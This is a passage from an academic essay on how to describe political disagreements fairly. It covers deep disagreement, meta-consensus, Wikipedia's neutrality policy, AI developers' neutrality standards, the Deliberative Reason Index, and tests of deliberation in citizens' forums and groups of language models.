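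Sometimes the parties cannot sort claims into credible and not credible because they do not agree on the words. Fogelin (1985), in *The Logic of Deep Disagreements*, argued that ordinary argument depends on how much the arguers already agree on, including what would settle the matter. When they disagree about those background commitments, which he called framework propositions, giving reasons no longer works. Some disagreements, he wrote, "by their very nature, are not subject to rational resolution". Two decades later *Deep Disagreement Reexamined*, the introduction to a journal issue that reprinted the article, called these claims "radical and shocking".

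Abortion is one of the standard examples. Two people can agree on when a heartbeat begins and when a fetus could survive outside the womb, and still disagree completely about whether a woman may end her pregnancy. Now suppose someone has to describe their dispute:

- "The parties disagree about when it is permissible to kill an unborn child."
- "The parties disagree about when the state may force a woman to stay pregnant."

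Each side would call its own sentence a plain statement of the facts. But nearly everyone believes that killing children is wrong, so a reader of the first sentence needs a very good reason to permit any abortion, while a reader of the second needs a very good reason to forbid one. Neither sentence proves that abortion is right or wrong. The philosopher Judith Jarvis Thomson argued in 1971 that abortion can be permissible even if the fetus is a person from conception, because a right to life does not include a right to use someone else's body. Most readers will not have her argument in mind, so the choice of noun will strongly influence their judgment.

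The medical word "fetus" is an obvious compromise, since it is accurate and opponents of abortion often use it themselves. They may still object to seeing it in every line, because people don't use the word when they congratulate a friend on her pregnancy. As with the Bloomfield figures on maintenance and rates, the objection is that giving prominence to something accurate can suggest a conclusion.

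The British philosopher W. B. Gallie argued in 1956 that some words name something complicated that people value, and that people keep arguing about the proper use of these words without anyone being able to show that the others are misusing them. He called these *essentially contested concepts*, and his examples included democracy, art and social justice. People can often end a verbal dispute by giving each meaning its own label, but that fails here because each side wants the word itself. Someone who thinks that only direct participation counts as real democracy will not accept "democracy type B" for what she believes in while her opponents keep the plain word.

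Dufek (2018), in *Democracy as Intellectual Taste?*, turns this into an objection to meta-consensus. To agree that they disagree, people must know that they are talking about the same thing, so a meta-consensus rules out disputes over what the main words mean. Those disputes make up much of political theory. He adds that even a shared dimension may conceal such a dispute, since one person contrasts equality with inequality and another contrasts it with freedom. He concludes that theorists of democracy can have a meta-consensus or their present diversity, but not both. But his argument is about a general theory of democracy, and he grants that theorists can find a common dimension for discussing a particular issue. Most disputes that anyone would want to describe are about particular issues.

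The most promising reply to all these objections is to include the dispute over words in the description. For abortion, the description might read: "Some people say 'unborn child', because they believe that what a pregnant woman carries has the same right to life as a newborn. Others say 'fetus', because they believe that it does not, or not yet." This favours neither noun and tells readers why the nouns matter. It is also compatible with Fogelin's thesis that argument cannot resolve a deep disagreement, since a description does not have to resolve the disagreement.

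How far the reply goes depends on what Fogelin meant. Henderson (2020) distinguishes two readings in *Resolution of Deep Disagreement*. In the first, each side holds some principles so deeply that argument cannot change them. The parties can then at least write those principles down side by side. In the second, the sides have too little in common to argue at all, and perhaps too little to draft a description together. An outsider could still write one, but the two sides might not recognise themselves in it.

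A harder problem is that some people will think it wrong to call the question open. An American abolitionist in 1850 might have refused to sign a statement that the parties "differ over whether enslaved people have the same rights as others". The statement was accurate, but signing it would have treated a settled moral truth as one opinion among several. Some opponents of abortion and some defenders of abortion rights feel the same way about the sentence on nouns, though from opposite sides. Recording the dispute over framing makes a text fairer, but it cannot make the text neutral between people who think the dispute is legitimate and people who don't.

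### Agreement that comes from a campaign

The critics mostly worry about unplanned assumptions, but leaders can also produce an agreed framing on purpose. Dryzek and Niemeyer draw on the political scientist Murray Edelman's idea of symbolic politics, in which leaders tie the outcome they want to a popular symbol, such as freedom, and the outcome they oppose to an unpopular one, such as communism. This appeals to voters partly because following a symbol takes less effort than working out a preference from their values and beliefs.

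Their example is Australia's debate over whether to replace the British monarch with a president. Under the proposal, parliament would have chosen the president. Monarchists opposed this, as did republicans who wanted a directly elected president. Together they attacked the proposal as a "politicians' republic", and voters rejected it in a 1999 referendum.

Researchers had held a deliberative poll on the question, in which a sample of citizens gives its views before and after a period of discussion. List, McLean and their colleagues measured how closely people's rankings of the options fitted a single line, and found that discussion did not change the fit. They attributed the high initial fit to the prominence of the issue, but Dryzek and Niemeyer think it equally plausible that the campaign produced it. Discussion did change the question that people agreed was at stake. The line ran from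 elitist to non-elitist beforehand, and from republican to monarchist afterwards.

An invented voter shows how this can happen. She ranks an elected president first, the monarchy second and a president chosen by parliament last. If the options are ordered by distance from the monarchy, parliament's choice is in the middle, and her ranking is not single-peaked because she likes the middle option least. If they are ordered by how much power they seem to give politicians, parliament's choice is at the far end, and her ranking is single-peaked. A group of such voters would look confused on the first ordering and consistent on the second. Measuring only how well rankings fit an ordering cannot show whether people reached that ordering by reasoning or took it from a slogan.

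Dryzek and Niemeyer offer their account as an alternative explanation and did not test it. An agonist would point out that parliament really would have chosen the president, and that a sensible person might act on a distrust of politicians. The people who organised the discussion also had their own sense of what the question was. The discussion may have freed people from a slogan, or it may have replaced the campaign's framing with a more respectable one. The change of dimension is consistent with both explanations, but it does show that an agreed framing can be shallow enough for a short discussion to replace it.

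### What a description has to include

These objections show that people describing a dispute should not present their description as free of any standpoint. They do not show that describing a dispute is pointless, and they suggest what else the description should include.

An agreed description should remain provisional. Friberg-Fernros and Schaffer, in *The consensus paradox*, argue that people who have reached agreement stop developing new arguments, forget the old ones and grow afraid to dissent. They imagine a parliament that bans abortion because it agrees that embryos have human status. Years later it must decide whether scientists may use embryos in research, when nobody has had to defend the premise for a long time. They mean the warning to cover weaker kinds of agreement too. Under a meta-consensus people still argue about the answer, so the greater danger is that they forget the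 question was ever put differently. Dating the description and stating who may reopen it, and how, can guard against this. The philosopher Seyla Benhabib's rules for fair discussion, which Mouffe reports, are a useful model. They allow anyone taking part to question the topic and the rules, and they allow people who were left out to join if they can show that the decision affects them. This makes an agreed framework less efficient, and so less attractive, because people will sometimes use the right to reopen first principles.

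The description should also list what it excludes, including options that were never up for discussion. For the Bloomfield jury, it would have included the fact that the organisers asked only about the road and not about ownership of the land. For climate change, it would list the claims its writers rejected as not credible, with the evidence for rejecting them. Mouffe asks for much the same when she says that people should admit that the limits they set are political. Readers who disagree with an exclusion can then argue against it, which is difficult if they don't know about it.

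Finally, it should record dissent from the description itself, in the dissenters' own words, much as a court publishes a minority opinion beside its judgment. The two Bloomfield community groups that refused to appear before the jury could each have had a paragraph on why they mistrusted it. Some people will refuse even this. Young's anti-poverty group might reasonably think that a paragraph of protest would make the county's report look fairer than it was. The report can still note the refusal and any reasons the group has given in public, but it should not count the group's silence as agreement.

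## Whether a machine should write the description

Writing a description that lists what it leaves out, includes dissenting views and stays open to revision takes a lot of work. A language model can do much of that work in minutes. Whether it should depends partly on what makes such a description fair, a question people had answered in several ways before language models existed.

### Human precedents

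Wikipedia has had a rule for describing disagreements, its neutral point of view policy, since February 2001. In the original statement of the policy, co-founder Jimmy Wales told editors to present ideas so that "both supporters and opponents can agree". He expected some ideologues to reject anything except a forceful statement of their own view, so he aimed for writing that "essentially rational people" could accept.

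A longer version turned this into a method in which editors describe a dispute without taking part in it. They convert an opinion into a fact by attributing it to someone ("Thomas Aquinas believed that God exists"), and they present the case they disagree with as sympathetically as they can, which they called "writing for the enemy". Early in 2001, when advocates were using the abortion article to trade insults, editors added a discussion of each moral and legal position, with its strengths and weaknesses. They thought it was an empirical question whether all the main participants in a dispute could accept such a text. As evidence that they could, the editors pointed out that good journalists and textbook writers produce such texts every day, but they did not say how often anyone had asked the participants.

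The editors also warned that an article's layout can take sides, because an opponent's points look weaker when they are refuted one by one than when they are gathered in their own section. Wikipedia's current guidance discourages separate sections for each side, because readers may take the main text as settled and the rest as dubious. Both warnings are reasonable, and it is hard to see what layout would satisfy both.

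Wikipedia's neutrality policy gives minority views less space. The early version measured a view's support either among experts or among the people concerned, and the two can differ a great deal. On the Bloomfield Track, the experts would include reef scientists from elsewhere, while the people concerned would mostly be residents. Wikipedia now measures support by publications instead. Risker (2026), in *A global standard for Neutral Point of View*, proposed a short common text for all language editions, under which articles should "reflect the range of knowledge available in reliable published sources". Editors could not override the text by consensus.

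An article can now pass Wikipedia's test of neutrality even if one side hates it. In *On genuine neutrality versus enforced consensus*, Wikipedia co-founder Sanger objects that a consensus someone has to enforce is not really a consensus, and that the position it protects may not be neutral. Editors still follow the older idea that opponents should agree on the description, though. The Signpost (2025), a newspaper by and for Wikipedia's editors, quotes an account of neutrality as an iterative process in which opponents compromise on wording until they have a description "acceptable to all".

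In *Fights, Games, and Debates* (1960), Anatol Rapoport, a mathematical psychologist who studied conflict, proposed a stricter rule. A debater first restates the opponent's position until the opponent is satisfied with the restatement, and then says under what conditions the position would be true. Rapoport borrowed the first step from the psychotherapist Carl Rogers. He hoped that people who felt understood would feel less threatened and listen better.

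Under Rapoport's rule, the person who holds a view judges whether it has been described fairly. This prevents caricature but not error, since a believer in a flat earth can be entirely satisfied with an account of flat-earth theory. The rule also applies to only one position at a time. A Pragmatist and a Preservationist could each approve the paragraph about their own view and still disagree about the order of the options, which neither paragraph covers.

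Scientists who advise governments face the same problem with more at stake. Edenhofer and Kowarsch (2015), in *Cartography of pathways*, ask how an assessment of environmental policy can be useful to governments without telling them what to do. They reject the usual answer, that politicians choose the goals and scientists neutrally work out the means, because the consequences of the means can change people's minds about the goals. In their example, a government wants to keep warming below 2°C as cheaply as possible, so it taxes carbon and subsidises renewable energy. The cheapest route uses a lot of bioenergy. Growing the crops raises food prices and changes land use, which may release more greenhouse gas. Food security then has to become a goal too, and people may want to reconsider the 2°C target itself.

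Edenhofer and Kowarsch conclude that researchers should act as mapmakers and leave the navigating to policymakers. Researchers would map several pathways, with the goals, means and likely consequences of each, and state the value judgements behind them. As scientists, they can agree on the quality of the statements about a pathway, but not on which pathway to take. There are far too many possible pathways to study them all, so somebody has to select a few. Edenhofer and Kowarsch quote the political scientist E. E. Schattschneider's remark that defining the alternatives is "the supreme instrument of power", and they want policymakers and other stakeholders to help with the selection.

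In Edenhofer and Kowarsch's approach, fairness comes from disclosing assumptions and choosing the pathways together, and nobody has to endorse the result. This may be better than requiring every party to approve the description. They report that some governments have strongly opposed any evaluation of policies already in force, so such a requirement could remove some of the most useful pages. They admit that the mapping takes immense effort and that academics get little credit for it.

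### The case for a machine author

The simplest argument for having a model write the description is that it costs less. In *Position: AI Should Facilitate Democratic Deliberation at Scale* (2026), Enríquez, Pei and Pentland observe that a citizens' assembly usually has 50 to 200 members, and that even well-funded deliberative polls reach only a few hundred people, because they need trained facilitators, venues and payments to participants. Open comment periods reach far more people, but those people mostly don't engage with one another's points, and officials struggle to find anything among the comments. A model can summarise and group thousands of contributions, and each additional person adds only the cost of computing, which has been falling roughly tenfold a year for work of the same quality. A model can also translate a text or put it in simpler language, so that more people can check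 what it attributes to them.

Rapoport's rule is also tiring to follow, because it requires someone to keep improving a case they think is wrong, on behalf of a person they may dislike. A model can produce a twentieth restatement as easily as the first.

A model also has no personal stake in the dispute, whereas a local mediator might own a house in Ayton or have a cousin on the council. This is a real advantage, but it is easy to overrate because the company that built the model may have interests of its own. *Why They Disagree* (Koçak, Puranam and Truong, 2026) used models from DeepSeek, Anthropic and OpenAI to map arguments about the risks of AI from several hundred podcast interviews. All three companies have a great deal at stake in that debate, which doesn't show that the map is wrong but is a reason to check it.

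Koçak and colleagues also argue that machine descriptions can help people outside the dispute. Undecided members of the public may want to know whether two experts differ over facts, forecasts or values, even if the experts never change their minds. An earlier project brought opposing experts on AI risk together for months of structured discussion, and they converged very little. Koçak and colleagues think a model can use public transcripts to give bystanders much of the same account of the disagreement, without anyone's cooperation.

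This is a modest claim and probably the strongest one for a machine author, because a description written for bystanders does not have to meet the hardest requirement, which is the disputants' approval. But the disputants also lose the chance to correct it. Koçak and colleagues acknowledge that two speakers in an actual conversation might clear up some of their apparent differences and discover others. A map drawn from transcripts shows where two sets of statements conflict, but the speakers might locate the conflict elsewhere.

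### The case against

Maurice Flechtner, a researcher at the University of Zurich, argues in *The Deliberative Deficit* that meta-consensus comes from people reasoning together and taking in each other's reasons. A model that finds wording everyone can accept may therefore create "the appearance of common ground instead of constructing it". He mainly criticizes the Habermas Machine, a system that drafts group statements from people's written opinions and revises them after feedback. He argues that high ratings for a statement could mean either that people understood one another or that the model found an inoffensive phrase, though he does not say the system's reported results are wrong.

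In his own experiments, groups of models discussed questions that citizens' assemblies had considered, and their opinions varied much less than people's. He suggests that the models, because of similar training, may start with a shared picture of each issue and so never do the work that makes a shared picture valuable.

Flechtner distinguishes a *tool*, whose output people treat as material for their own thinking, from an *epistemic agent*, whose output they treat as reasoning with weight of its own. He still accepts models as tools that synthesise information, translate, or suggest considerations a person may have missed. Whether a model is a tool or an agent depends more on its users than on the software. Once people start trying to win an argument with the chatbot, he thinks, they are treating it as an agent.

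The argument that a text cannot contain understanding is convincing, but it applies whoever writes the text, so it is less convincing as a case against machines in particular. A human mediator can also find an inoffensive phrase, and a county official who writes up a public meeting is not building anyone's understanding. The experiments are more relevant to whether models can stand in for citizens than to whether they can describe what citizens think. One finding does apply to description. If models share a narrow picture of an issue, their descriptions may leave out the same things, and having a second model check the first will not help much.

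Rapoport's rule illustrates Flechtner's point more clearly than his experiments do. Restating an opponent's view partly benefits the person who restates it, because they have to work out why anyone would hold it. If a model restates the view instead, the opponent may be just as satisfied with the wording, but the other side has done none of that work.

*How Democratic is Open AI's Democratic Inputs Program?* (Moats and Ganguly, 2024) includes an exchange that shows how wording can drift. The paper reviews ten projects, each with a US$100,000 grant from OpenAI, that tested ways for the public to shape the behaviour of AI. In one, a chatbot asked people how a model should respond to someone considering an abortion. A participant wrote that such a person needs support from somebody who will not push any choice, and information about what help and medical care are available. The chatbot's summary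 was that the participant valued helping others decide according to their own values and needs, free of other people's agendas. The summary left out the help and medical care, which made it easier for other people to agree with, and the plan was to have them vote on statements distilled from such exchanges.

Moats and Ganguly also doubt that any procedure for consulting people is neutral. At British public hearings on nuclear power in the 1970s, the rules on evidence sidelined activists who wanted to argue about economics rather than safety. A machine author would probably have a similar problem, since people who distrust AI may stay away. OpenAI itself noted that people anxious about AI were perhaps less willing to take part. If they do stay away, a description that every participant endorses will reveal little about the views of those who object to the method.

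A more general objection is that no model can be neutral. Jillian Fisher and colleagues argue in *Political Neutrality in AI Is Impossible* (2025) that selecting training data, designing a system and judging its answers all involve contestable choices, and that people disagree about what neutrality means. Following the philosopher Joseph Raz, Fisher and colleagues treat neutrality as a matter of degree and suggest ways to approximate it. A model can decline to answer, present a range of reasonable views, or disclose its slant. A market with many models of different leanings might also be more neutral as a whole than any one of them.

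Mouffe would say the same of any human chairperson, so the argument is no reason to prefer human authors to machines. Even if it is correct, some descriptions could still be much fairer than others.

A model that is slanted, or that habitually lists options in a certain order, affects every dispute people ask it about, whereas a slanted mediator affects only one. Anthropic acknowledges this in the constitution it wrote to guide the behaviour of its model Claude. Because Claude talks with so many people, nudging them toward its own views could have "an outsized effect on society", and the company also worries about "a homogenization of views". Wikipedia also reaches a huge number of people, but its readers all see the same article, and anyone who dislikes a sentence can look up who wrote it and argue for a change. A chatbot's answer is usually private, and one user's correction doesn't change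 the answer the next user gets.

### What developers promise and the US government requires

The parties to a dispute will never review most of these answers, so much depends on the standards developers set for their models.

*Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) describes OpenAI's Model Spec as the company's formal framework for how its models behave. When OpenAI announced a revision in February 2025, it said that its models should avoid "steering users with an agenda" and should default to objectivity, while being willing to explore any topic from any perspective. *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0*, by the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz, lists "Assume an objective point of view" and "Present perspectives from any point of an opinion spectrum" among that version's rules. OpenAI also said that it would stop announcing every update, so the wording may have changed. In October 2025, OpenAI said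 that "ChatGPT shouldn't have political bias in any direction". The news report *OpenAI wants to stop ChatGPT from validating users' political views* pointed out that OpenAI never defined bias. OpenAI tested for particular behaviours, such as one-sided coverage and echoing a user's charged language.

Anthropic's constitution asks Claude to offer "balanced perspectives where relevant" and to be wary of promoting its own views. On politics, Anthropic wants Claude to "err on the side of providing balanced information" and to maintain factual accuracy. In November 2025, the company described its aim as "political even-handedness", with competing views treated "with equal depth" (Fortune, 2025). Anthropic's *An update on our election safeguards* (April 2026) promises "comprehensive, accurate, and balanced responses".

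President Trump's executive order of July 2025, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*, set out two principles for the models that federal agencies buy. Under "truth-seeking", models must put historical accuracy, scientific inquiry and objectivity first, and acknowledge uncertainty. Under "ideological neutrality", they must be "neutral, nonpartisan tools" that do not favour "ideological dogmas such as DEI" (diversity, equity and inclusion). In December 2025 the Office of Management and Budget told agencies to write these principles into their contracts. The order does not regulate what companies offer the public.

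| Standard | Wording | What makes an answer fair | Who checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia, 2001 | "both supporters and opponents can agree" | Acceptability to reasonable people on each side | Editors, who may be on either side |
| OpenAI, 2025 | "defaulting to objectivity" | Accuracy, and no agenda | OpenAI |
| Anthropic, 2026 | "comprehensive, accurate, and balanced" | Balance and accuracy together | Anthropic |
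| US executive order, 2025 | "neutral, nonpartisan tools" | Accuracy, and no built-in ideology | The agency buying the model |

Balance and accuracy conflict when the evidence favors one side, because equal treatment would make both sides look equally well supported. Wikipedia's editors handle this by weighting each view according to its support in reliable sources. Anthropic gives Claude more freedom. It wants Claude's confidence to follow the evidence even where this is "in tension with the positions of official scientific or government bodies". This will alarm readers who trust those bodies, but it may be the only rule in the table that readers who distrust them would accept.

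The executive order demands neutrality and, in the same sentence, calls one side's cause a dogma. Its supporters would reply that developers had already slanted their models, and the order cites an image generator that changed the race or sex of popes and of America's founders. Either way, a supporter of DEI programmes is unlikely to accept the order's idea of neutrality. But the order also lets developers include ideological judgements if users can readily see them, and lets vendors comply by disclosing documents such as a model's instructions. This openness is close to what Edenhofer and Kowarsch ask of scientists.

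These standards mostly no longer require a description to be acceptable to all sides. The closest is a passage in Anthropic's constitution, which says Claude should be able to argue for a position in terms that its holders would recognise and endorse. This is almost Rapoport's rule, but it doesn't require asking anyone who holds the position.

Some of Anthropic's honesty rules would even discourage a model from writing a text to please everyone. The company calls it "epistemic cowardice" to give deliberately vague answers to avoid controversy or placate people. A model that followed this rule could not write that all parties "want what is best for the region in the long term" just to collect signatures. Anthropic also counts selective emphasis and misleading implication as deception, even when every statement is true. That would cover the line in the Bloomfield specimen that printed the road's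 maintenance cost beside the residents' rates, if the model put them together to suggest a conclusion, though a Pragmatist and a Preservationist would disagree about whether it had.

### A draft or a finished account

The two camps disagree less than their titles suggest. Enríquez and colleagues want people to validate whatever a model generates, and models to offer several options instead of one recommendation, since people tend to stick with the first thing they see. Flechtner wants people to keep authority over what counts as a good reason. All of them could accept a model's description of the Bloomfield dispute as a draft for the residents to criticize, but would not want a shire council to adopt it unread.

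They would have more trouble agreeing on how much of the draft a model may write. Enríquez and colleagues prefer a model that *discovers* agreement among things people have said to one that *generates* a statement for them to agree to. The distinction works for a list of shared opinions, but a description of a disagreement always contains sentences that no participant has said. Somebody has to write how the positions relate, such as "People differ over which should come first when the two conflict", and the Optimists would reject that sentence. So a model limited to discovery could report each side's views, but people would have to write the joint sentences, which cause most of the trouble.

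A sensible division of labour might be for the model to collect and summarise what each side has said, and for each side to correct its own part. The parties would then write the joint lines themselves, or choose between drafts that arrange the options differently, one by access and one by road or no road. If they also restated each other's views before seeing the model's version, they would keep some of the benefit that Rapoport had in mind. But this takes time, and saving time was a large part of the reason to use a model. A council in a hurry could call the model's text a draft, allow a week for comments and receive none, so the text would stand without either side having corrected it.

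Koçak and colleagues' bystanders are in a different position, because they need a finished description. The author can at least give them the transcripts along with the map and tell them that the disputants have not approved it. Someone who asks a chatbot what the abortion debate is about also gets a finished description, but usually without transcripts or that warning, and no opponent of abortion or defender of abortion rights will see the answer in time to object.

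## Whether deliberation produces this agreement, in people and in language models

Flechtner, like Dryzek and Niemeyer, thinks that people reach a shared understanding of a dispute by reasoning together. Political scientists built the Deliberative Reason Index (DRI) to measure whether discussion has this effect, and researchers have since used it to test language models.

### How the index works

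The index is based on an idea that Niemeyer and Dryzek set out in 2007. If two people see an issue in the same terms, they should agree about what to do roughly as much as they agree about the reasons, so people who share few reasons should want different things. A pair's *intersubjective consistency* is how closely these two levels of agreement match.

Niemeyer, Veri and colleagues (2024), in *How Deliberation Happens*, turned this into a score for a whole group. The calculation has four steps:

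1. Each participant sorts or rates 20 to 40 statements about the issue, from "most agree" to "most disagree". Researchers take the statements from public debate, and they mix values, factual beliefs and attitudes. One of the Bloomfield statements was that erosion from the Track is permanently damaging the reefs.
2. Each participant ranks a few policy options, usually fewer than ten.
3. For every pair of participants, the researchers calculate how closely their answers to the statements correlate, and separately how closely their rankings of the options correlate. A correlation of 1 means that two people put everything in the same order, and −1 that they put everything in opposite orders.
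4. The researchers compare the two correlations for each pair and combine the results for the group.

Participants answer in private, before and after the discussion.

Researchers carry out the comparison in two ways. Niemeyer and colleagues plot each pair as a point on a graph, with agreement on reasons along the bottom and agreement on options up the side. They then measure how far the point lies from the diagonal line on which the two are equal. Flechtner, in *The Deliberative Deficit*, subtracts one correlation from the other and ignores the sign. His gap is always about 1.41 times the distance to the diagonal (the square root of two), so both methods agree on which pairs are more consistent. His formula for the group is:

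DRI = 1 − 2 × (the average gap over all pairs)

Suppose three residents rank the five options for the Track. Alice's order is closure, status quo, stabilise, upgrade, bitumen. Bruce's is the same, except that he prefers the status quo to closure. Carol's is stabilise, status quo, upgrade, bitumen, closure. The correlation between two rankings of five options is 1 − S/20, where S is the sum of the squared differences in rank. Alice and Bruce differ by one place on two options, so S is 2 and their correlation is 0.9. The correlation is −0.1 for Alice and Carol, and 0.2 for Bruce and Carol.

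The table adds invented figures for how much the three agree on the statements. Each cell shows agreement on the statements first, then agreement on the options.

| Pair | Before discussion | They find out why they differ | Carol changes her ranking instead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alice and Bruce | 0.6 and 0.9 (gap 0.3) | 0.8 and 0.9 (gap 0.1) | 0.6 and 0.9 (gap 0.3) |
| Alice and Carol | 0.6 and −0.1 (gap 0.7) | 0.1 and −0.1 (gap 0.2) | 0.6 and 0.6 (gap 0) |
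| Bruce and Carol | 0.5 and 0.2 (gap 0.3) | 0.3 and 0.2 (gap 0.1) | 0.5 and 0.7 (gap 0.2) |
| Average gap | 0.43 | 0.13 | 0.17 |
| **DRI** | **0.13** | **0.73** | **0.67** |

In the middle column, nobody changes their mind about the road. Carol discovers that she disagrees with the other two about more than she had thought, and the score rises because their reasons now account for their choices. This is the sort of change that theorists of meta-consensus hope for. In the last column, nobody's reasons change, but Carol moves closure from last place to third, and the score rises almost as much. Researchers cannot distinguish the two cases from the index alone, so they also have to look at how each kind of agreement changed.

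A score of 1 means every pair is perfectly consistent. Niemeyer and colleagues report that scores mostly fall between 0 and 1, and that random answers score near 0. Flechtner gives the range of his version as −1 to 1, but two people who agreed on every statement and ranked the options in opposite orders would score −3.

Scores from different studies are hard to compare because each issue needs its own survey and the formula can vary. *deliberr* (Kreia Umbelino and Veri, 2026), a software package for calculating the index, includes an "original" and an "adjusted" version of the formula. It also includes a test that shuffles the data thousands of times and counts how often the shuffled answers score as high as the real ones.

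### The Bloomfield jury again

The 12 Bloomfield jurors scored −0.07 before their four days together and 0.49 afterwards, the largest rise that Niemeyer and colleagues found. Niemeyer and Dryzek had earlier measured the same change by calculating, across all 66 pairs of jurors, the correlation between a pair's agreement on reasons and its agreement on options. This correlation rose from −0.12 to 0.75. At the start, how far two jurors agreed on reasons did not help predict how far they agreed on options, but by the end it accounted for 56% of the variation in their agreement on options.

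The average correlation between jurors' reasons rose only from 0.45 to 0.52, while the average correlation between their rankings rose from 0.13 to 0.72. At the start, seven jurors ranked closure last and two ranked it first. At the end, seven ranked it first and none ranked it last, and 11 of the 12 ranked bitumen last. Two jurors who started with opposite rankings finished with identical ones.

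So the score rose mainly because preferences converged, much as in the last column of the table. Niemeyer and colleagues argue, in line with their theory, that the jurors already agreed on a good deal, but misleading claims from campaigners on both sides had kept them from acting on it. Environmentalists had said that the Track was ruining the reef, and its supporters had said that residents needed it for access. When the jurors could rate each statement freely, all of them accepted both claims before the jury met and rejected both afterwards.

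The witnesses, or a few confident jurors, may instead have persuaded the others to dislike the road. Niemeyer and colleagues reply that conformity should lower the index, because people would come to agree more on the options but not on the reasons. This is true of a group that already agrees on the options at least as much as on the reasons. The Bloomfield jurors agreed much less on the options than on the reasons, so almost anything that brought their rankings together would have raised the index. The private surveys make social pressure less likely, since nobody gained by pretending to agree. A witness could still have persuaded the jurors, though jurors should change their minds when the evidence is good.

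The rise to 0.75 is better evidence that the jurors' reasons and choices had become consistent, because it requires pairs who differed more on the reasons to differ more on the options too. But the 66 pairs come from only 12 people, and Niemeyer and Dryzek point out that the measure works badly when nearly everyone agrees about everything.

Niemeyer and Dryzek also considered whether the jurors had arrived without real opinions and formed them during the four days, so they separated the pairs by camp. Before the jury met, two Preservationists who agreed more on the reasons also tended to agree somewhat more on the options. For pairs made up of a Preservationist and someone else, the relationship was negative before the jury met (−0.27) and positive by the end (0.75). This suggests that jurors had been fairly coherent within their own camps and that the inconsistency was between camps. Because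 there were so few jurors, Niemeyer and Dryzek treat the result as only indicative.

The jury is therefore weak evidence that deliberation produces meta-consensus. It had no control group, and its members came to agree on much of the answer as well as on the question. The discussion cannot have produced normative meta-consensus, since no juror was hostile to either value at the start. The jurors instead changed which factual claims they took seriously. The evidence for this comes more from their ratings, what they said during the four days and interviews afterwards than from the index.

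### Nineteen forums

Niemeyer and colleagues calculated the index for 19 forums in Western countries, including Bloomfield. Most brought together randomly selected citizens. The topics included medical biobanks, energy policy, genome editing and a bridge in Fremantle, Western Australia. Scores rose in 16 forums and fell in three. Eleven of the 16 rises were statistically significant at the 5% level in a one-sided test for increases. On average, taking part raised a person's score by about 0.11.

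Only two of the studies had a control group. In Uppsala, Sweden, two groups of citizens deliberated about begging. One group heard a briefing on how to deliberate well, and its score rose from 0.34 to 0.53. The other worked out its own rules and had some mindfulness training, and its score rose from 0.43 to 0.67. The control group was 20 people who filled in the surveys at the same two times without deliberating, and their score fell from 0.40 to 0.28. In an Australian study of genome editing, the citizens' jury's score rose from 0.34 to 0.47, while the control group's barely changed (0.43 to 0.45).

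These comparisons are the best evidence that deliberation has an effect. However, the Uppsala control group's fall of 0.12 shows how much the score of 20 people can change without deliberation. Six of the 16 rises were no bigger than that. The control groups also did not have the experts and briefing papers that the deliberators learned from. Niemeyer and colleagues say that information alone can raise the index somewhat and that its effect is hard to separate from that of discussion, though they find that discussion has at least as strong an effect.

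The feature that mattered most was what happened at the start, which Niemeyer and colleagues call *group building*. Averaging the changes they list for each forum gives a steady pattern:

| Preparation at the start | Forums | Average change in DRI |
|---|---|---|
| Little or none | 1 | −0.13 |
| Formal introductions | 3 | 0.04 |
| Organisers brief the group on good discussion | 4 | 0.13 |
| Participants work out their own rules | 10 | 0.20 |
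| Their own rules, plus mindfulness training | 1 | 0.24 |

This makes sense, since people who have agreed on how to treat each other may be more willing to listen. But organisers who plan the first morning carefully probably plan the rest carefully too, so the table may partly reflect generally good organisation. In the Uppsala study, where the topic and survey were the same across groups, the group with the most preparation gained only 0.05 more than the group that got a briefing.

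Group building seemed to help most on complex issues, those with a broad remit, a lot of technical content or a large geographical scale. Longer forums did no better than shorter ones, and participants' age, gender and education made little difference. Niemeyer and colleagues found no overall benefit from a direct link to policy, although many people assume that citizens deliberate better when their decision will count. On the most complex issues, such a link was associated with lower scores. They suspect that people who expect to influence a decision start to act strategically. These last findings come from an analysis that estimates six effects of forum design and issue type from 16 forums, so they are better treated as hypotheses.

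If the suspicion is right, it will be harder to get the parties to a real dispute to agree on a description of it, because they nearly always have something to win. Two of the forums consisted of stakeholders, people with an organised interest in the issue, and each had a counterpart made up of ordinary citizens. The citizens, who had less at stake, did better in both cases. On forests, they gained 0.13 and the stakeholders 0.08. On biobanks, they gained 0.29 and the stakeholders lost 0.07. Niemeyer and colleagues call this comparison very provisional, and Veri and Niemeyer have since examined the influence of stakeholders and of voting in *Deliberative reason and the effect of minipublic configurations*.

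### What a high score can hide

The index measures whether reasons and preferences fit together across a group. It contains no question about whether participants think one another's values are legitimate, so a group can score well even if they don't.

A town council could be split into two camps whose members agree with one another about every statement and every option, while the two camps give exactly opposite answers. Both correlations would be 1 for any pair within a camp and −1 for any pair from different camps. Because the two correlations are equal for every pair, the council would get a perfect score of 1, even if the camps despised each other. Niemeyer and colleagues would say that such a group at least understands how its reasons lead to its preferences. That may be true, but its members might just as easily think their opponents' reasons are wicked or insane.

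The opposite error is also possible. A Preservationist and an Optimist in the first Bloomfield table could agree on 41 of the 42 statements and differ only over whether the road helps or harms the forest, which would be enough to make them want opposite things. If they both knew this, they would understand their disagreement perfectly, yet the index would show a huge gap because it weights all the statements equally. A group could therefore lower its score by discovering that its disagreement depends on a single belief.

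A group's score can also rise because some members leave. In a forum on climate change, the most committed sceptics began to behave strategically when decision-makers were in the room, and gave up on the process once they realised their views would not prevail. Niemeyer and colleagues report that the group's deliberative reason improved after the sceptics had gone, but losing one side is a failure if the aim is a description that all sides can accept.

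Flechtner concedes that the index ignores power and recognition and registers only the outward signs of reasoning together. No one in these studies writes a description of the disagreement and asks the participants to sign it. A high score might make participants more likely to agree on such a description, but nobody has shown that it does.

The field is small, and most of the tests so far come from people who favour the theory. Niemeyer and Dryzek developed it, Niemeyer organised the Bloomfield jury, and both men wrote the 19-forum study with two other researchers. That does not make the results wrong, and others can check them because the data are public.

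### Groups of language models

Flechtner tested whether language models that talk to one another show the same effect as citizens. He had groups of five models discuss topics from 12 real citizens' assemblies. Each group held two rounds of discussion in random speaking order, and every model saw the transcript so far. The models also completed the assembly's survey before and after the discussion.

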